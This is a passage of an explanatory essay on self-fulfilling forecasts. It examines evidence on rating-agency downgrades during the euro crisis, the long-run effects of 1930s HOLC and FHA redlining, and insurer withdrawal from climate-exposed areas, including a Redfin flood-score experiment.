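In October 2009, Greece's newly elected government announced that the year's budget deficit would be more than double the 6% of GDP its predecessor had projected. The final figure was 15.6%. Fitch cut Greece's rating from A to A− that month and to BBB+ in December. Gibson, Hall and Tavlas (2015), in *Spreads, sovereign ratings and bank ratings in the euro financial crisis*, count 18 more downgrades of the Greek government by March 2012, along with 76 downgrades of the country's four largest banks.

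Greece's spread, the gap between its ten-year interest rate and Germany's, rose from 2.3 percentage points at the end of 2009 to more than 30 in early 2012. By then Greek banks could no longer use their government's bonds as collateral at the ECB, and had to borrow from the Bank of Greece at a higher cost. A self-fulfilling forecast would produce this pattern, but so would investors discovering that the government had borrowed more than it could repay.

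One way to separate the two is to look at the days around each announcement. Afonso, Furceri and Gomes did this in *Sovereign credit ratings and financial markets linkages* for 24 EU countries, using daily data from 1995 to October 2010, which covers only the start of the crisis. They measured how a country's spread changed from the day before an announcement to the day after, relative to the EU average. A downgrade or a negative outlook (a warning that a downgrade may follow) raised the spread by 0.08 percentage points, about twice the typical movement over two days. Positive announcements had little or no effect.

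Spreads showed no clear rise in the month or two before bad news from the agencies, which counts against the idea that agencies only repeat what investors already know. But over one to two weeks, past changes in ratings helped predict changes in spreads, and vice versa. Economists call this two-way Granger causality, but it doesn't require causation. A falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them, and a downgrade could predict higher spreads in the same way if both followed from bad budget figures that the agency had noticed first.

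Afonso and colleagues also found that countries downgraded within the past six months paid about half a point more than countries with the same rating and no recent downgrade. The downgrade itself may have had a lasting effect, or investors may have seen that conditions in those countries were still getting worse. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a downgrade based on a country's finances from one caused by, for instance, an agency's mistake.

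*Credit Rating Agency Downgrades and the Eurozone Sovereign Debt Crises* (Baum, Karpava and colleagues, 2014) examined nearly 150 rating announcements and the daily yields (the interest rates investors earn) on four countries' five-year bonds in 2011 and 2012, during the worst of the crisis. When an agency downgraded any euro area government, yields rose in France, Italy and Spain and fell in Germany. Baum and colleagues interpret this as investors moving money from weaker governments to the strongest one. Unlike Afonso and colleagues, they found no sign that yields predicted ratings.

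These effects are in the direction a self-fulfilling forecast would produce, but they are tiny. Spanish yields rose by about 0.016 percentage points a day on the day of the downgrade and the day after, Italian yields by 0.011 and French yields by 0.008. German yields fell by 0.007 a day around the most important announcements. Even if both days' increases had lasted, Spain would have paid only about €31 million more a year on €100 billion of new debt. The effects also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers included more days after the announcement. Their conclusion that the shift "dramatically reduced" Germany's borrowing costs therefore goes well beyond their estimates.

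The true effects may be larger, however, because the calculation held constant that day's change in the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure investors against a government's default. A downgrade probably raises that price too, so holding it constant would hide part of the downgrade's effect.

Aizenman and colleagues studied credit default swaps, which insure against a government's default, using monthly data on 26 EU countries from 2005 to August 2012. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that a one-notch upgrade was associated with a fall of about 0.45 percentage points in the yearly cost of this insurance. During the crisis, the response to rating changes became much larger in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain than elsewhere.

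Apart from the very lowest ratings, the response was strongest at BB+, the first grade below investment grade. This is some of the better evidence that ratings do more than carry information, because the rules on who may hold a country's bonds change suddenly between BBB− and BB+, even though its finances do not.

### The loop between governments and banks

Studies of single announcements can miss effects that build up over months. Gibson and colleagues describe how one downgrade may lead to others. The first downgrade raises the interest rate the government pays, which worsens the country's prospects and gives a second agency a reason to downgrade too. The downgrade also hurts the country's banks, which hold a lot of their own government's debt. Since each euro area government was responsible for rescuing its own banks, weaker banks made the government look riskier.

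They estimated this loop for Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, using monthly data from 1998 to March 2013. In their equations, spreads depend on the government's rating, the government's rating depends on spreads and bank ratings, and bank ratings depend on spreads and the government's rating. The equations also include economic conditions such as growth, public debt and surprises in the budget.

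A permanent one-notch downgrade of a government eventually grew to about 2.9 notches, with more than half of the adjustment in the first two years. A ten-percentage-point rise in the debt-to-GDP ratio lowered the rating by 0.13 of a notch at first, but by 1.2 notches after five years. By then it had also added 1.36 points to the spread.

If 2.9 is the multiplier 1/(1 − s) from the previous section, the feedback strength s is about 0.66. That is probably too high, because part of the growth comes from ratings adjusting slowly rather than from the response of investors and banks. But even 0.66 is below 1, so on these estimates the feedback loop made the crisis considerably worse but did not grow without limit.

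The same equations did not fit every country well. They predicted that Spain's spread would rise by 14.5 points, but it peaked at 5.5. They predicted a rise of 21.9 points for Greece, where the spread peaked at 33.6. Gibson and colleagues take this as evidence that markets treated Greece as a special case.

Greece might also have fallen from a good equilibrium to a bad one, but these equations could not have detected that. They are linear, like the first town's response curve in the previous section, so they have only one equilibrium for any set of economic conditions.

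### The case for the agencies as messengers

El-Shagi and von Schweinitz designed their study to find a second, bad equilibrium if there was one. They used data on 46 countries going back to 1980 to estimate two curves. One gives the yield that investors demand at each rating, and the other gives the rating that agencies tend towards at each yield. Both curves could bend, so they could cross more than once.

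The curves crossed only once, at a rating of AA− and a yield of about 2.5%. At lower ratings, the yields that investors typically demanded were too low to justify further downgrades, so ratings tended to recover. The researchers checked this by re-estimating the curves on many simulated datasets, and in 98% of them every rating below A− was under upward pressure.

They also found that downgrades come late. On average, yields peaked at about the time of a downgrade and then fell. The Asian crisis of 1997 followed a similar order. Baum and colleagues note that capital began to leave in the spring and summer, but the agencies didn't start downgrading the countries until October. They also describe the agencies as late to warn about Greece.

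A rating agency that downgrades a country after investors have started to leave can't have started the crisis, but it can make it worse. The economists Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs accused the agencies of doing this in Asia. A late downgrade may even do more damage than an early one, because it comes when the country most needs to borrow.

El-Shagi has also argued that the critics contradict themselves by saying both that ratings are obviously wrong and that most investors follow them. This is a fair point about investors who are free to choose, but it applies less to triggers and investment rules, which require a response to the rating whether or not anyone believes it.

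The study estimated that a two-notch downgrade had no significant effect on yields for countries with good ratings. But a fall from B+ to B− raised yields for more than six years, by about three percentage points at the peak, and a fall from B− to CCC raised them by more than 12 percentage points after two years. Countries that had defaulted took a median of 81 years to return to AA−. Although the rating can eventually recover, the effect on taxpayers would be much the same as if the country were stuck in a second equilibrium.

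To test whether the early downgrades could explain Greece's collapse, El-Shagi and von Schweinitz simulated what would normally follow from the country's position in mid-2010, when its rating was at the edge of investment grade. Actual ratings and yields stayed close to the simulation until the end of that year and then became far worse. The researchers attribute the difference to the recession and political opposition to reform.

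One weakness of this argument is that the model contains only ratings and yields, so it treats a recession as an outside event. Higher borrowing costs for the government, banks and firms may have helped cause the Greek recession. If so, a feedback loop that ran through the Greek economy would look like an outside shock in the results. An average over 46 countries and three decades could also miss a loop that operates mainly in a currency union during a crisis.

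Low ratings do not always keep yields high. From the summer of 2012, yields in the weaker euro area countries fell quickly, perhaps because of central-bank policy, while their ratings stayed very low. This fits the view that rating agencies follow markets, but it would also fit a self-fulfilling loop that outside intervention had interrupted.

### Firms capped by their country's rating

A better test would use rating changes that are unrelated to the borrower, such as those caused by the sovereign ceiling. Suppose a government's rating falls from A to A−. An exporter rated A will usually lose a notch too, even if its business is as sound as before, while a firm rated BBB keeps its rating. Both firms face the same recession and the same government, so if the exporter cuts back more, the downgrade is a likely reason.

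When agencies downgrade a government, they are more likely to also downgrade firms rated equal to or slightly above it, according to Gillum's (2017) digest of *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017). The study found that borrowing became more expensive for these firms, and that they reduced their investment and their use of credit markets.

Adelino and Ferreira (2014) applied the same method to banks. After a government's downgrade, banks at the ceiling cut lending and raised loan rates more than otherwise similar banks below it. They also lent less to foreign borrowers. A slump at home should not much reduce foreigners' demand for loans, so the banks' own difficulty in raising money better explains the drop.

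Capped firms are by definition among the best-rated in their country, and may differ from other firms in ways that matter during a crisis. This problem does not arise in the same form in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2017), which studies American local governments. In 2010, Moody's recalibrated its municipal bond rating scale, which raised some local governments' ratings although their finances had not changed. The paper uses these upgrades to show that limits on a local government's borrowing can significantly affect local employment and growth.

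Together these studies are strong evidence that ratings do more than convey information. An agency can change how much a firm invests or a bank lends by changing a rating for reasons unrelated to that firm or bank. For a debt crisis to reinforce itself, though, the lost investment and lending must also make the government more likely to default. Comparing capped with uncapped firms cannot measure this effect, because the comparison cancels out whatever affects the whole country equally, including any damage the downgrade does to the government's finances.

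## Redlining and its long-run effects

In the 1930s, federal agencies graded neighbourhoods in American cities for mortgage risk, and later censuses recorded how those neighbourhoods changed. Economists can therefore examine whether lost credit led to actual decline, which the studies of capped firms could not measure. "Redlining" means refusing people credit because of where they live, and many people trace the word to the red ink on one agency's maps.

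### Two agencies and their maps

The federal government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages. In three years it bought more than a million loans and refinanced them on easier terms. Between 1935 and 1940 it also drew the famous maps of 239 cities. Its staff, advised by local brokers, appraisers and lenders, graded each neighbourhood A (green), B (blue), C (yellow) or D (red, the riskiest).

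The graders considered the age, condition and price of the houses, but also who lived in them. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, quote a 1937 appraisal manual that listed "infiltration of a lower grade population" among the signs of a C area. In a D area, this and the other changes that marked a declining area had already taken place. According to the notes on one red area in Tacoma, Washington, it might have been yellow if not for its Black and "low class Foreign" families.

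The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, had more power over new lending. It insured lenders against default, and by 1949 it covered the mortgages on a third of newly built homes. In its 1934 manual, the FHA warned against "the ingress of undesirable racial or nationality groups". It instructed valuers to mark a property down, or reject it, if people from those groups might move into the area during the life of the mortgage. The FHA could therefore refuse to insure mortgages on an all-white street because of a forecast about its future residents.

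The FHA also had its own maps. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) shows that the FHA was using data on individual city blocks, including residents' race, before the HOLC began its first survey. FHA officials explained their methods to lenders and let them consult the maps, while the HOLC tried to keep its maps inside the government.

In a 2020 draft of the paper, Fishback and colleagues examine FHA-insured loans made in three cities between 1935 and 1940. Black borrowers received 0.9% of the loans in Baltimore, where 3.6% of homeowners were Black, and 2.4% in Greensboro, North Carolina, where 11.7% of homeowners were Black. They received none of the loans in Peoria, Illinois.

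### How a low grade could lower a neighbourhood

Suppose a house needs a new roof that costs $600. If buyers can easily get mortgages, the new roof adds $800 to the price of the house, so the owner replaces the old one. If most buyers have to pay cash, the new roof adds only $400, so the owner patches the old one. When many owners on a street make the same choice, the houses deteriorate and prices fall further.

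Scarce credit also means that more people rent instead of own, and rented houses tend to wear out faster. Some Black families who could not get a mortgage bought "on contract" instead. They paid more interest than a bank would have charged, did not own the house until the final payment, and could lose everything they had paid if they broke the terms.

An appraiser who returned ten years later would find lower prices and houses in worse repair, both of which were reasons for a low grade. Appraisers also recorded on the HOLC's form whether mortgage money was available in the area, so one lender's refusal became part of the description that the next lender might read.

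The FHA's beliefs about race could be self-fulfilling in a similar way. According to the historian Richard Rothstein, cited in *On the Impact of Federal Housing Policies on Racial Inequality* (Ali, 2022), the agency justified its policy by claiming that a Black family's arrival would lower the value of white-owned homes nearby. If lenders stop financing purchases on a street once a Black family moves in, the remaining owners have fewer potential buyers and prices are likely to fall.

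The HOLC's grades could do the most harm if many lenders used them, but historians disagree about how many lenders saw the maps. Fishback and colleagues found no evidence that the detailed area descriptions reached private firms. However, thousands of brokers and lenders had helped to make the maps, and Aaronson and colleagues cite a historian who argues that the HOLC's parent agency taught lenders to draw their own maps with the same four grades.

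### Comparing streets on either side of a line

Aaronson and colleagues studied 149 mapped cities and compared homes within a quarter mile of each boundary. This comparison alone can't isolate the maps' effect, because the two sides differed before the maps existed. In 1930, houses on the D side of D–C boundaries were worth about 15% less than those on the C side.

They therefore laid a grid over each city and looked for lines the HOLC could have drawn but didn't. They gave the most weight to grid lines with gaps like those at the real boundaries in 1910, 1920 and 1930. Along these comparison lines, the gap in house values had disappeared by 1950. Along the real D–C boundaries, it grew to about 25% by 1980 and then shrank to less than 3% by 2010. The D side also became more heavily Black. By 1970, the gap in the Black share of residents had grown by 11 percentage points more than along the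 comparison lines.

Part of this contrast may come from the method. Local brokers put the real boundaries where they knew one neighbourhood ended and another began, while some of the grid lines may have divided unlike streets only by chance, in which case the gap would have faded anyway. Aaronson and colleagues largely avoid this problem in a second test, which uses the real boundaries that were least likely according to their statistical model, such as a line the HOLC may have drawn just to close off a shape on the map. The gap in the Black share of residents across these D–C boundaries grew from less than one percentage point before the maps to nine points by 1970.

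The boundaries between C and B areas help answer the first section's objection that an allocator may be using a forecast to excuse hostility it would have acted on anyway. Almost no Black families lived on either side of these boundaries in 1930, yet gaps in home ownership and house values grew there too, and some were larger than at the D–C boundaries. Hostility to existing Black residents can't explain this, though fear that Black families would move in might.

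By these estimates, the maps account for 15% to 30% of the gap in home ownership between whole C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and for 40% of the gap in house values. The rest of each gap has other causes, many of which the graders could already see. Where FHA and HOLC boundaries coincided, the estimates include the effects of both. Aaronson and colleagues could compare only one FHA map, Chicago's, with the HOLC's. The two maps gave the same grade to areas holding 82% of the city's population.

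### Cities too small to map

The brokers may simply have been good at predicting which streets would decline. Economists can check this because the HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 residents, and the brokers' foresight shouldn't make cities just above that cutoff do worse than cities just below it.

Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities of 40,000 to 50,000 people with 26 unmapped cities of 30,000 to 40,000. In 1930, 48% of households in the mapped cities owned their homes, compared with 46% in the unmapped ones. By 1980, the rates were 55% in the mapped cities and 58% in the unmapped ones. The researchers found no such pattern around a population of 25,000, where no rule changed.

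Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, used the same cutoff but set out to estimate each grade separately. They therefore needed to know which parts of the unmapped cities the HOLC would have coloured red. They trained an algorithm on 1930 census data from the mapped cities to grade areas about the size of a city block. In a test on blocks left out of the training, it matched the HOLC's grade 91% of the time. It was probably less accurate in the unmapped cities, because the test blocks came from the same cities as the training blocks and were often next to them.

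They then compared, for example, the red areas of Phoenix, Arizona, with areas of Raleigh, North Carolina, that the algorithm had coloured red. By 1940, house values were about 8% lower in D areas and 5% lower in C areas than expected from the comparison. The Black share of residents in D areas was 1.3 percentage points higher. They could detect the effect on house values until the early 1980s, but not after.

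In red (D-graded) areas that were mostly Black, home values fell by about 12% and home ownership by 3.7 percentage points, while neither changed significantly in D areas with many European immigrants. The same grade therefore seems to have done more harm where residents had fewer other ways to borrow or move, although the study did not measure those alternatives directly.

Two things make these results less certain. The census did not record house values before 1930, so Hynsjö and Perdoni could not check whether prices in the two groups of cities had been moving together. The effects also appeared remarkably fast, within about four years of maps that few people were supposed to see. Fishback and colleagues think it unlikely that the maps could have meaningfully affected outcomes in the 1940 census. In support of their results, Hynsjö and Perdoni repeated the exercise at false cutoffs between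 50,000 and 80,000 and found no consistent effect.

The two teams also disagree about home ownership. Hynsjö and Perdoni found a lasting fall in low-income D areas but not across D areas as a whole, while Aaronson and colleagues found a fall across entire cities. Their samples and data differ. The cutoff only allows comparisons among small cities, so neither team can say much about Chicago or New York.

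### What was there before the maps

Fishback and colleagues object to the popular story because the HOLC had already made about 90% of its loans when it began its surveys in September 1935, so it could not have used the maps to decide whom to rescue. It had lent heavily in the areas it later coloured red, which received 60% of its Philadelphia loans. In 1940, Black households held 4.5% of HOLC mortgages, the same as their share of homeowners, but only 2.6% of other lenders' mortgages.

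They also looked at who lived near the boundaries in nine of the largest northern cities. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were already 9% lower on the D side than on the C side, and the Black share of residents was five percentage points higher. The HOLC's staff had drawn their lines where neighbourhoods already differed.

More than 95% of Black homeowners in these cities lived in areas that became red, although 92% of homeowners in the red areas were white. To estimate how much of this concentration came from biased mapping, Fishback and colleagues redrew the boundaries. Moving every boundary 100 metres into the red area would have put about 20% of Black households outside it. Removing only the unusual cluster of Black households just inside the boundaries would have taken out far fewer. They conclude that biased mapping explains only 4% to 20% of the concentration,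 because most Black families lived deep inside poor districts.

This range measures only bias in placing the boundaries. It takes the poverty and low house prices of Black neighbourhoods as given, but these were partly the result of earlier discrimination, so even a grader with no prejudice could have drawn much the same map. From 1924, estate agents' code of ethics prohibited them from introducing residents of any race who would harm property values, and many deeds barred sales to Black buyers. Fishback and colleagues acknowledge that racism had helped create the conditions that the graders recorded as risk.

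Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, found a similar problem in Birmingham, Alabama. They digitised the city's 1940 census blocks by hand and compared nearby blocks with different grades. Households in the lower-graded blocks were about 10 percentage points less likely to own their home. The modern gaps at HOLC boundaries may therefore mostly predate the maps.

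Cragun and Barnett treat 1940 as too early for the maps to have had much effect, which is debatable if Hynsjö and Perdoni are right. But Hynsjö and Perdoni estimate that the maps had lowered home ownership in D areas by only 1.2 points by 1940, which would explain little of a 10-point gap. The Birmingham result is a strong reason to distrust studies that only compare the two sides of a boundary today. It casts less doubt on the work of Aaronson and colleagues, who measured the earlier gaps and tried to adjust for them.

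### Which claims survive

Private discrimination had already separated Black and white neighbourhoods and lowered prices in the Black ones before the HOLC drew its maps. This discrimination probably accounts for most of the difference between the maps' red and yellow areas in 1940. The maps did not begin redlining, and the HOLC did not use them to refuse loans.

The comparisons using unlikely boundaries and the population cutoff both support a narrower claim, that grading a neighbourhood low made it worse than it would otherwise have been. The two comparisons have different weaknesses. The effect on house prices seems to have been moderate and to have lasted for several decades. It is less clear how much of it came from the HOLC's own maps, from lenders who copied the method, and from the FHA.

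The FHA's responsibility for the denial of credit is the best documented, because it had written rules about race, a large share of the market and very few Black borrowers. In Baltimore, Greensboro and Peoria, its loans followed nearly the same pattern before and after the HOLC drew its maps, which suggests the FHA did not need them. But the FHA's effect on neighbourhoods is harder to measure, because its rules applied nationwide and almost all of its own maps have disappeared.

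Ali estimated the FHA's effect by comparing counties with different amounts of FHA-insured lending between 1935 and 1939. Because the FHA may have chosen thriving counties, he also used each county's distance from the FHA office responsible for it, which affected how much insurance the county received. He found no clear effect on the racial gap in home ownership. But raising a county's FHA activity from the 25th percentile to the 75th widened the racial gap in home values by 10% to 12% in 1940.

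A gap like this can widen without any Black-owned house losing value, if cheap credit raises the price of white-owned houses. The FHA directed new credit to other neighbourhoods, which could leave Black neighbourhoods behind even if it withdrew nothing from them.

### Decline after the rule has gone

The HOLC finished its maps by 1940, but the FHA went on insuring loans, and Congress did not ban racial discrimination in housing finance until the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Further laws followed in the 1970s, including the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which pressed banks to lend in poorer areas. Damage before 1968 could have come from a rule still in use, so the effects that remained after these laws are better evidence that the harm from withdrawing credit can continue after the rule behind it ends.

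| What researchers compared | Source | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| House prices in C and D areas, mapped against unmapped cities | Hynsjö and Perdoni | Lower until the early 1980s, then no detectable effect |
| House values across D–C boundaries | Aaronson and colleagues | Less than 3% lower on the D side in 2010 |
| Home ownership across the least likely C–B boundaries | Aaronson and colleagues | 3.5 points lower on the C side in 2010 |
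| Home ownership in low-income D areas, mapped against unmapped cities | Hynsjö and Perdoni | 5.6 points lower in 2010 |

In low-income areas, house prices recovered sooner than home ownership. One likely reason is that a house's price depends on how much the next buyer can borrow, so it can rise soon after lenders return. Ownership depends more on savings, and a family that rented through the 1950s and 1960s had no house to sell or leave to its children.

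Other losses were physical or political. Aaronson and colleagues cite Krimmel's finding that the number of homes on the D side of boundaries fell by 20% relative to the C side between 1940 and 1970. They also suggest that residents of low-graded areas had less political influence, which may have made it easier for governments to put motorways and clearance projects there. These losses, like the closed school in the earlier example, remain after a lender changes its forecast.

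The new laws may have caused the recovery in prices, since the timing fits, but they applied everywhere at once, so there are no unaffected cities to compare. Red areas may also have recovered because their old, run-down buildings were cheap to replace.

Even if the neighbourhood had fully recovered, not everyone who had lived there would have benefited. Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, linked children in the 1940 census to their tax records from 1974 and 1979 and to the 2000 census. They used the same two boundary methods as the earlier study, so they can't fully separate the HOLC's effects from the FHA's either. They found that children from the lower-graded side of a boundary got less education, earned less as adults and lived in poorer neighbourhoods. By the time of the tax records, which date from after the Fair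 Housing Act, these children were at least in their thirties, so better access to mortgages on the streets where they grew up could no longer change their schooling.

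## Insurers leaving areas exposed to climate damage

An insurer that leaves an area can cut off credit there as redlining did, though less directly, because American mortgage lenders require borrowers to keep their houses insured. Residents of the coastal town in the first section could lose access to mortgages this way even if banks considered them as creditworthy as before.

The full chain has several links, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

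| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A forecast of catastrophe leads to higher premiums or non-renewals | Measured, though insurers also leave for other reasons |
| Costly or missing cover leads to missed payments, foreclosures and refused loans | Measured, but the size is in doubt |
| Fewer people want to buy, and house prices fall | Measured for premiums and for published risk scores; conflicting for non-renewals |
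| Lower prices reduce the town's tax revenue | Mostly conjecture |
| A poorer town protects itself less well against the next disaster | Conjecture |

### How many policies insurers are dropping

A non-renewal is an insurer's decision not to continue a policy when its term, usually a year, ends. NYU Stern's *When Homeowners Insurance Disappears* reports that insurers declined to renew more than 2 million American homeowners' policies in 2024. According to NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, the non-renewal rate rose by 96% to 216% between 2018 and 2024, depending on the region.

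Those increases start from a low base. In 2024, insurers dropped between 11.7 and 25.1 of every 1,000 policies, depending on the region, according to The Close's *NAIC Data*. *Examining Homeowner Property Insurance Market Dynamics* (Czajkowski and Harms, 2026) calls the national market "operationally strong", but also reports that more than half of insurers wrote fewer policies in 2024 than in 2018.

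The rate has risen much faster in some states than in the country as a whole. In Louisiana, it rose from 0.55% in 2018 to nearly 3% in 2024, according to Weiss Ratings' *Homeowners in Florida and California Dropped by Their Insurance Companies*. California had the second-highest rate in 2025, at 2.93%, according to the same firm's *Utah Homeowners Dropped by Insurers at Highest Rate in Nation*. That was slightly below its 2024 rate but 3.6 times its 2018 rate.

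The home insurance market showed signs of easing in 2026. Matic's *2026 Home Insurance Report* (2026) found that the average number of quotes available per person was 27% higher than in 2025, although premiums in six states, including California and Florida, were still rising by at least 10% a year. Matic's figures come from its own business, so they may not represent the whole market. *Insurers pressed to "manage down" climate numbers, insiders warn* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a memo in which senior underwriters, reinsurers and brokers describe a quiet retreat from climate risk.

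Most owners who lose a policy probably find another, but often a worse one. Some turn to their state's insurer of last resort, and others to "surplus lines" companies, which face fewer limits on what they charge. If one of these companies fails, state guarantee funds generally won't pay its customers' claims. Weiss Ratings found that surplus lines companies' income from California homeowners grew from $85 million in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2025.

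### From the forecast to the policy

Insurers charge more and renew fewer policies where they expect damage. Resources for the Future's *Weather Extremes Disrupt Insurance Markets* describes a federal analysis that found higher premiums and more non-renewals in zip codes where weather threatened a larger share of building value. Those areas also had more claims, so insurers may have been reacting to past losses as much as to forecasts.

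The Senate Budget Committee's *Next to Fall*, which published county-level non-renewal data for every state, found the highest rates in the counties most exposed to hazards such as wildfires and hurricanes. The committee concluded that climate change is driving the increase in non-renewals. The county pattern doesn't establish this, because many of those counties were dangerous before insurers began to leave. It is good evidence that insurers avoid danger, but it can't show how much of the recent increase comes from climate change.

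State rules also affect whether insurers leave. *When Insurers Withdraw* (2026), a study of mortgage lenders, compared California's border counties with the counties across the state line, which have similar weather. Non-renewal rates were 1.2 percentage points higher on the California side, a gap larger than the average American county's non-renewal rate of 0.8%. One likely reason is that California was slow to let insurers raise prices. Insurance Business's *E&S growth exposes widening split in US homeowners market* reports that the state takes an average of 336 days to approve a new rate, and that insurers have increasingly left or cut back as a result.

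In *How local homeowners insurance market stress impacts urban and suburban housing markets*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, Kahn and Miller also argue against a purely climatic explanation. They conclude that the crisis is more complicated and more urban than the usual account suggests. In California, for example, about 90% of surplus-lines home policies cover urban homes, many with no obvious exposure to wildfire. Brookings' *The race and place based factors influencing homeowners insurance* adds land-use policy, zoning and histories of racial exclusion to the causes of instability, so some places that lenders once avoided may now be having trouble with insurers.

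The best evidence on premiums comes from *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (Keys and Mulder, 2024). Most American borrowers pay for their insurance through their mortgage company, and the paper uses those payments to work out 74 million premiums between 2014 and 2024. A home in an area with one standard deviation more disaster risk cost $220 a year more to insure in 2017 and $615 more in 2024.

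Part of the increase came from reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for their own largest losses. Its price more than doubled between 2017 and 2024. Insurers can pay for house fires spread over many years from their ordinary income, but the losses from a hurricane that destroys many homes in one night can be too large for that. Keys and Mulder compared zip codes with similar expected losses but different chances of losing many homes at once. Where losses tended to come together, premiums closely followed the price of reinsurance, including a small dip in the late 2010s. By 2024, the rise in reinsurance prices had added $425 a year to premiums in the most exposed tenth of zip codes and led insurers to cancel policies in the most exposed counties.

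Reinsurance prices affected premiums most in places where hurricane and wildfire risk is likely to grow by 2053, based on models from the First Street Foundation, a non-profit. A homeowner's policy lasts only a year, so an insurer has no direct reason to charge today for a storm in 2050. Keys and Mulder take the result as a sign that global investors have already started to revise their view of the risk.

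### From the policy to the mortgage

If a homeowner lets her insurance lapse, the company that collects her mortgage payments can buy a policy and add the cost to her bill. Such policies usually cost more and cover less. An owner who cannot afford the new bill may fall behind on the mortgage. Buyers may also be unable to get a loan for a house nearby if no insurer will cover it.

The Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, found that rising premiums cause more borrowers to miss mortgage payments, whether or not a government-sponsored company backs the loan. *When Insurers Withdraw* studied new loans by comparing the same bank's decisions in the same year across counties with different non-renewal rates. A one-percentage-point increase in the non-renewal rate was followed the next year by a fall of 0.33 to 0.39 percentage points in the share of applications or loan dollars that banks approved.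 Banks approved about 93% of applications, and the fall amounts to roughly one extra refusal in every 250 to 300 applications.

The fall was larger, between 0.64 and 0.73 points, in counties with no recorded disaster losses the year before, so recent storm damage does not seem to explain the refusals. Large banks cut back most, but total mortgage lending in the affected counties did not measurably fall, and interest rates showed no consistent change. Other lenders may have made the loans that the large banks turned down, in which case these counties did not depend much on any one bank.

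Mary Billings, Stephen Ryan and Han Yan found much larger effects using county data from 2018 to 2023. According to NYU Stern's summary, a one-percentage-point increase in non-renewals is associated with a foreclosure rate 0.91 points higher, home values 8.3% lower (16.5% for cheaper homes) and retail sales 8.6% lower. The effects are also stronger in communities with more socially vulnerable residents.

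An increase of one percentage point would more than double the average county's non-renewal rate, but the foreclosure figure still looks too large to be a direct effect. If both rates count roughly the same homes, there are about 91 extra foreclosures for every 100 extra non-renewals. Yet almost 40% of owner-occupied homes have no mortgage to foreclose on, and many owners who lose a policy find another. A high non-renewal rate is probably a sign of wider problems, including steep premium increases for neighbours who kept their insurance.

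Financial hardship may also cause some non-renewals. Insurers drop houses with worn-out roofs or unrepaired hazards, and owners who can't afford a new roof are more likely to be behind on their mortgages. In a county where many people have lost their jobs, non-renewals and foreclosures could therefore rise together without either causing the other. The summary is inconsistent about causation, describing each result as an association but non-renewals as a trigger for a "broader economic cascade".

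### From the mortgage to house prices

*When Insurers Withdraw* covers American counties in the same years, so it offers a check on the figure for home values. It found no fall in house prices after non-renewals rose. If anything, prices grew slightly faster the following year, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the study controlled for regional conditions. The test would probably have detected an 8.3% fall in the following year, but it could miss a fall that happened within the same year or took several years to develop.

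*Cotality* (Jergler, 2026), an article about a report by the property-data company Cotality, gives a local example. In Dare County, on the coast of North Carolina, insurers did not renew 13% of policies in 2023, and home values fell by about 10%. The report does not establish that one caused the other. But if each extra point of non-renewals lowered values by 8.3%, values in Dare County should have fallen by well over half, so the 8.3% figure clearly should not be applied everywhere. The relationship may weaken at high rates, or the two data sources may count non-renewals differently.

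Keys and Mulder have a better way to measure the effect of insurance on home prices. They use the cost of reinsurance, which depends on world markets and so cannot have risen because one American town declined. They estimate that by 2024, the extra premiums caused by reinsurance costs had lowered home values by an average of nearly $44,000 in the most exposed tenth of zip codes. Where the risk of hurricanes and wildfires was also likely to grow a lot, the fall was 11%. Both figures are relative to less exposed places, so prices in the exposed areas could still have risen.

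A $44,000 price reduction is a large response to an extra $425 a year. A buyer who expects to pay that amount forever, and who discounts future costs at 5% a year, should offer only $8,500 less for the house. Justifying a $44,000 reduction would take a discount rate of about 1%, which Keys and Mulder acknowledge is relatively low. Buyers may instead expect the extra cost to keep growing. If they discount at 5% but expect growth of 4% a year, they should offer $42,500 less. That expectation would have been plausible in 2024, since NAIC's figures show average premiums rising by 2.4% to 5.3% a year after inflation.

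Buyers may also treat a rising premium as a warning about the house. Or they may have become more afraid of hurricanes and fires when reinsurers did, in which case some of the $44,000 would have been lost even if premiums had stayed the same. The method rules out the town's own decline as the cause of the higher premiums, but it cannot completely rule out this shared fear.

### What a flood score does by itself

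*Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the property website Redfin that separated the effect of a forecast from everything else that happens in a risky place. In late 2020, Redfin randomly divided 17.5 million users into two groups without telling them. One group saw each home's flood score, from 1 to 10, and its chance of flooding over 30 years. The other group saw the same pages without this information. The forecasts came from the First Street Foundation, and sellers could not see them.

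Among users who had been viewing homes with a high flood risk, those who saw the flood scores were viewing homes with 12% less risk after two months. The homes they made offers on had flood scores about 57% lower than the homes chosen by similar users who did not see scores. They were no less likely to make an offer, and the response was similar in Democratic and Republican areas.

Redfin randomised users rather than houses, so by chance some houses attracted more viewers who could see the scores. Fairweather and colleagues used this variation to measure the effect on prices. A high-risk home sold for about $7,000 (1.7%) less if all of its Redfin viewers in the experiment saw the score than if none did. The flood risk was the same in either case, so the forecast itself lowered the price.

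The participants made up only about 8% of the housing market. Fairweather and colleagues calculate that if the effect grew in proportion to the share of buyers who see the score, showing it to every buyer would lower the price by around 21%, or $85,000. This figure is much less certain than the $7,000. The effect could grow faster than in proportion, because when only a few buyers have seen the score, a buyer who hasn't can still outbid them. It could also level off, because a lower price attracts buyers who know how to flood-proof a house or don't mind the risk.

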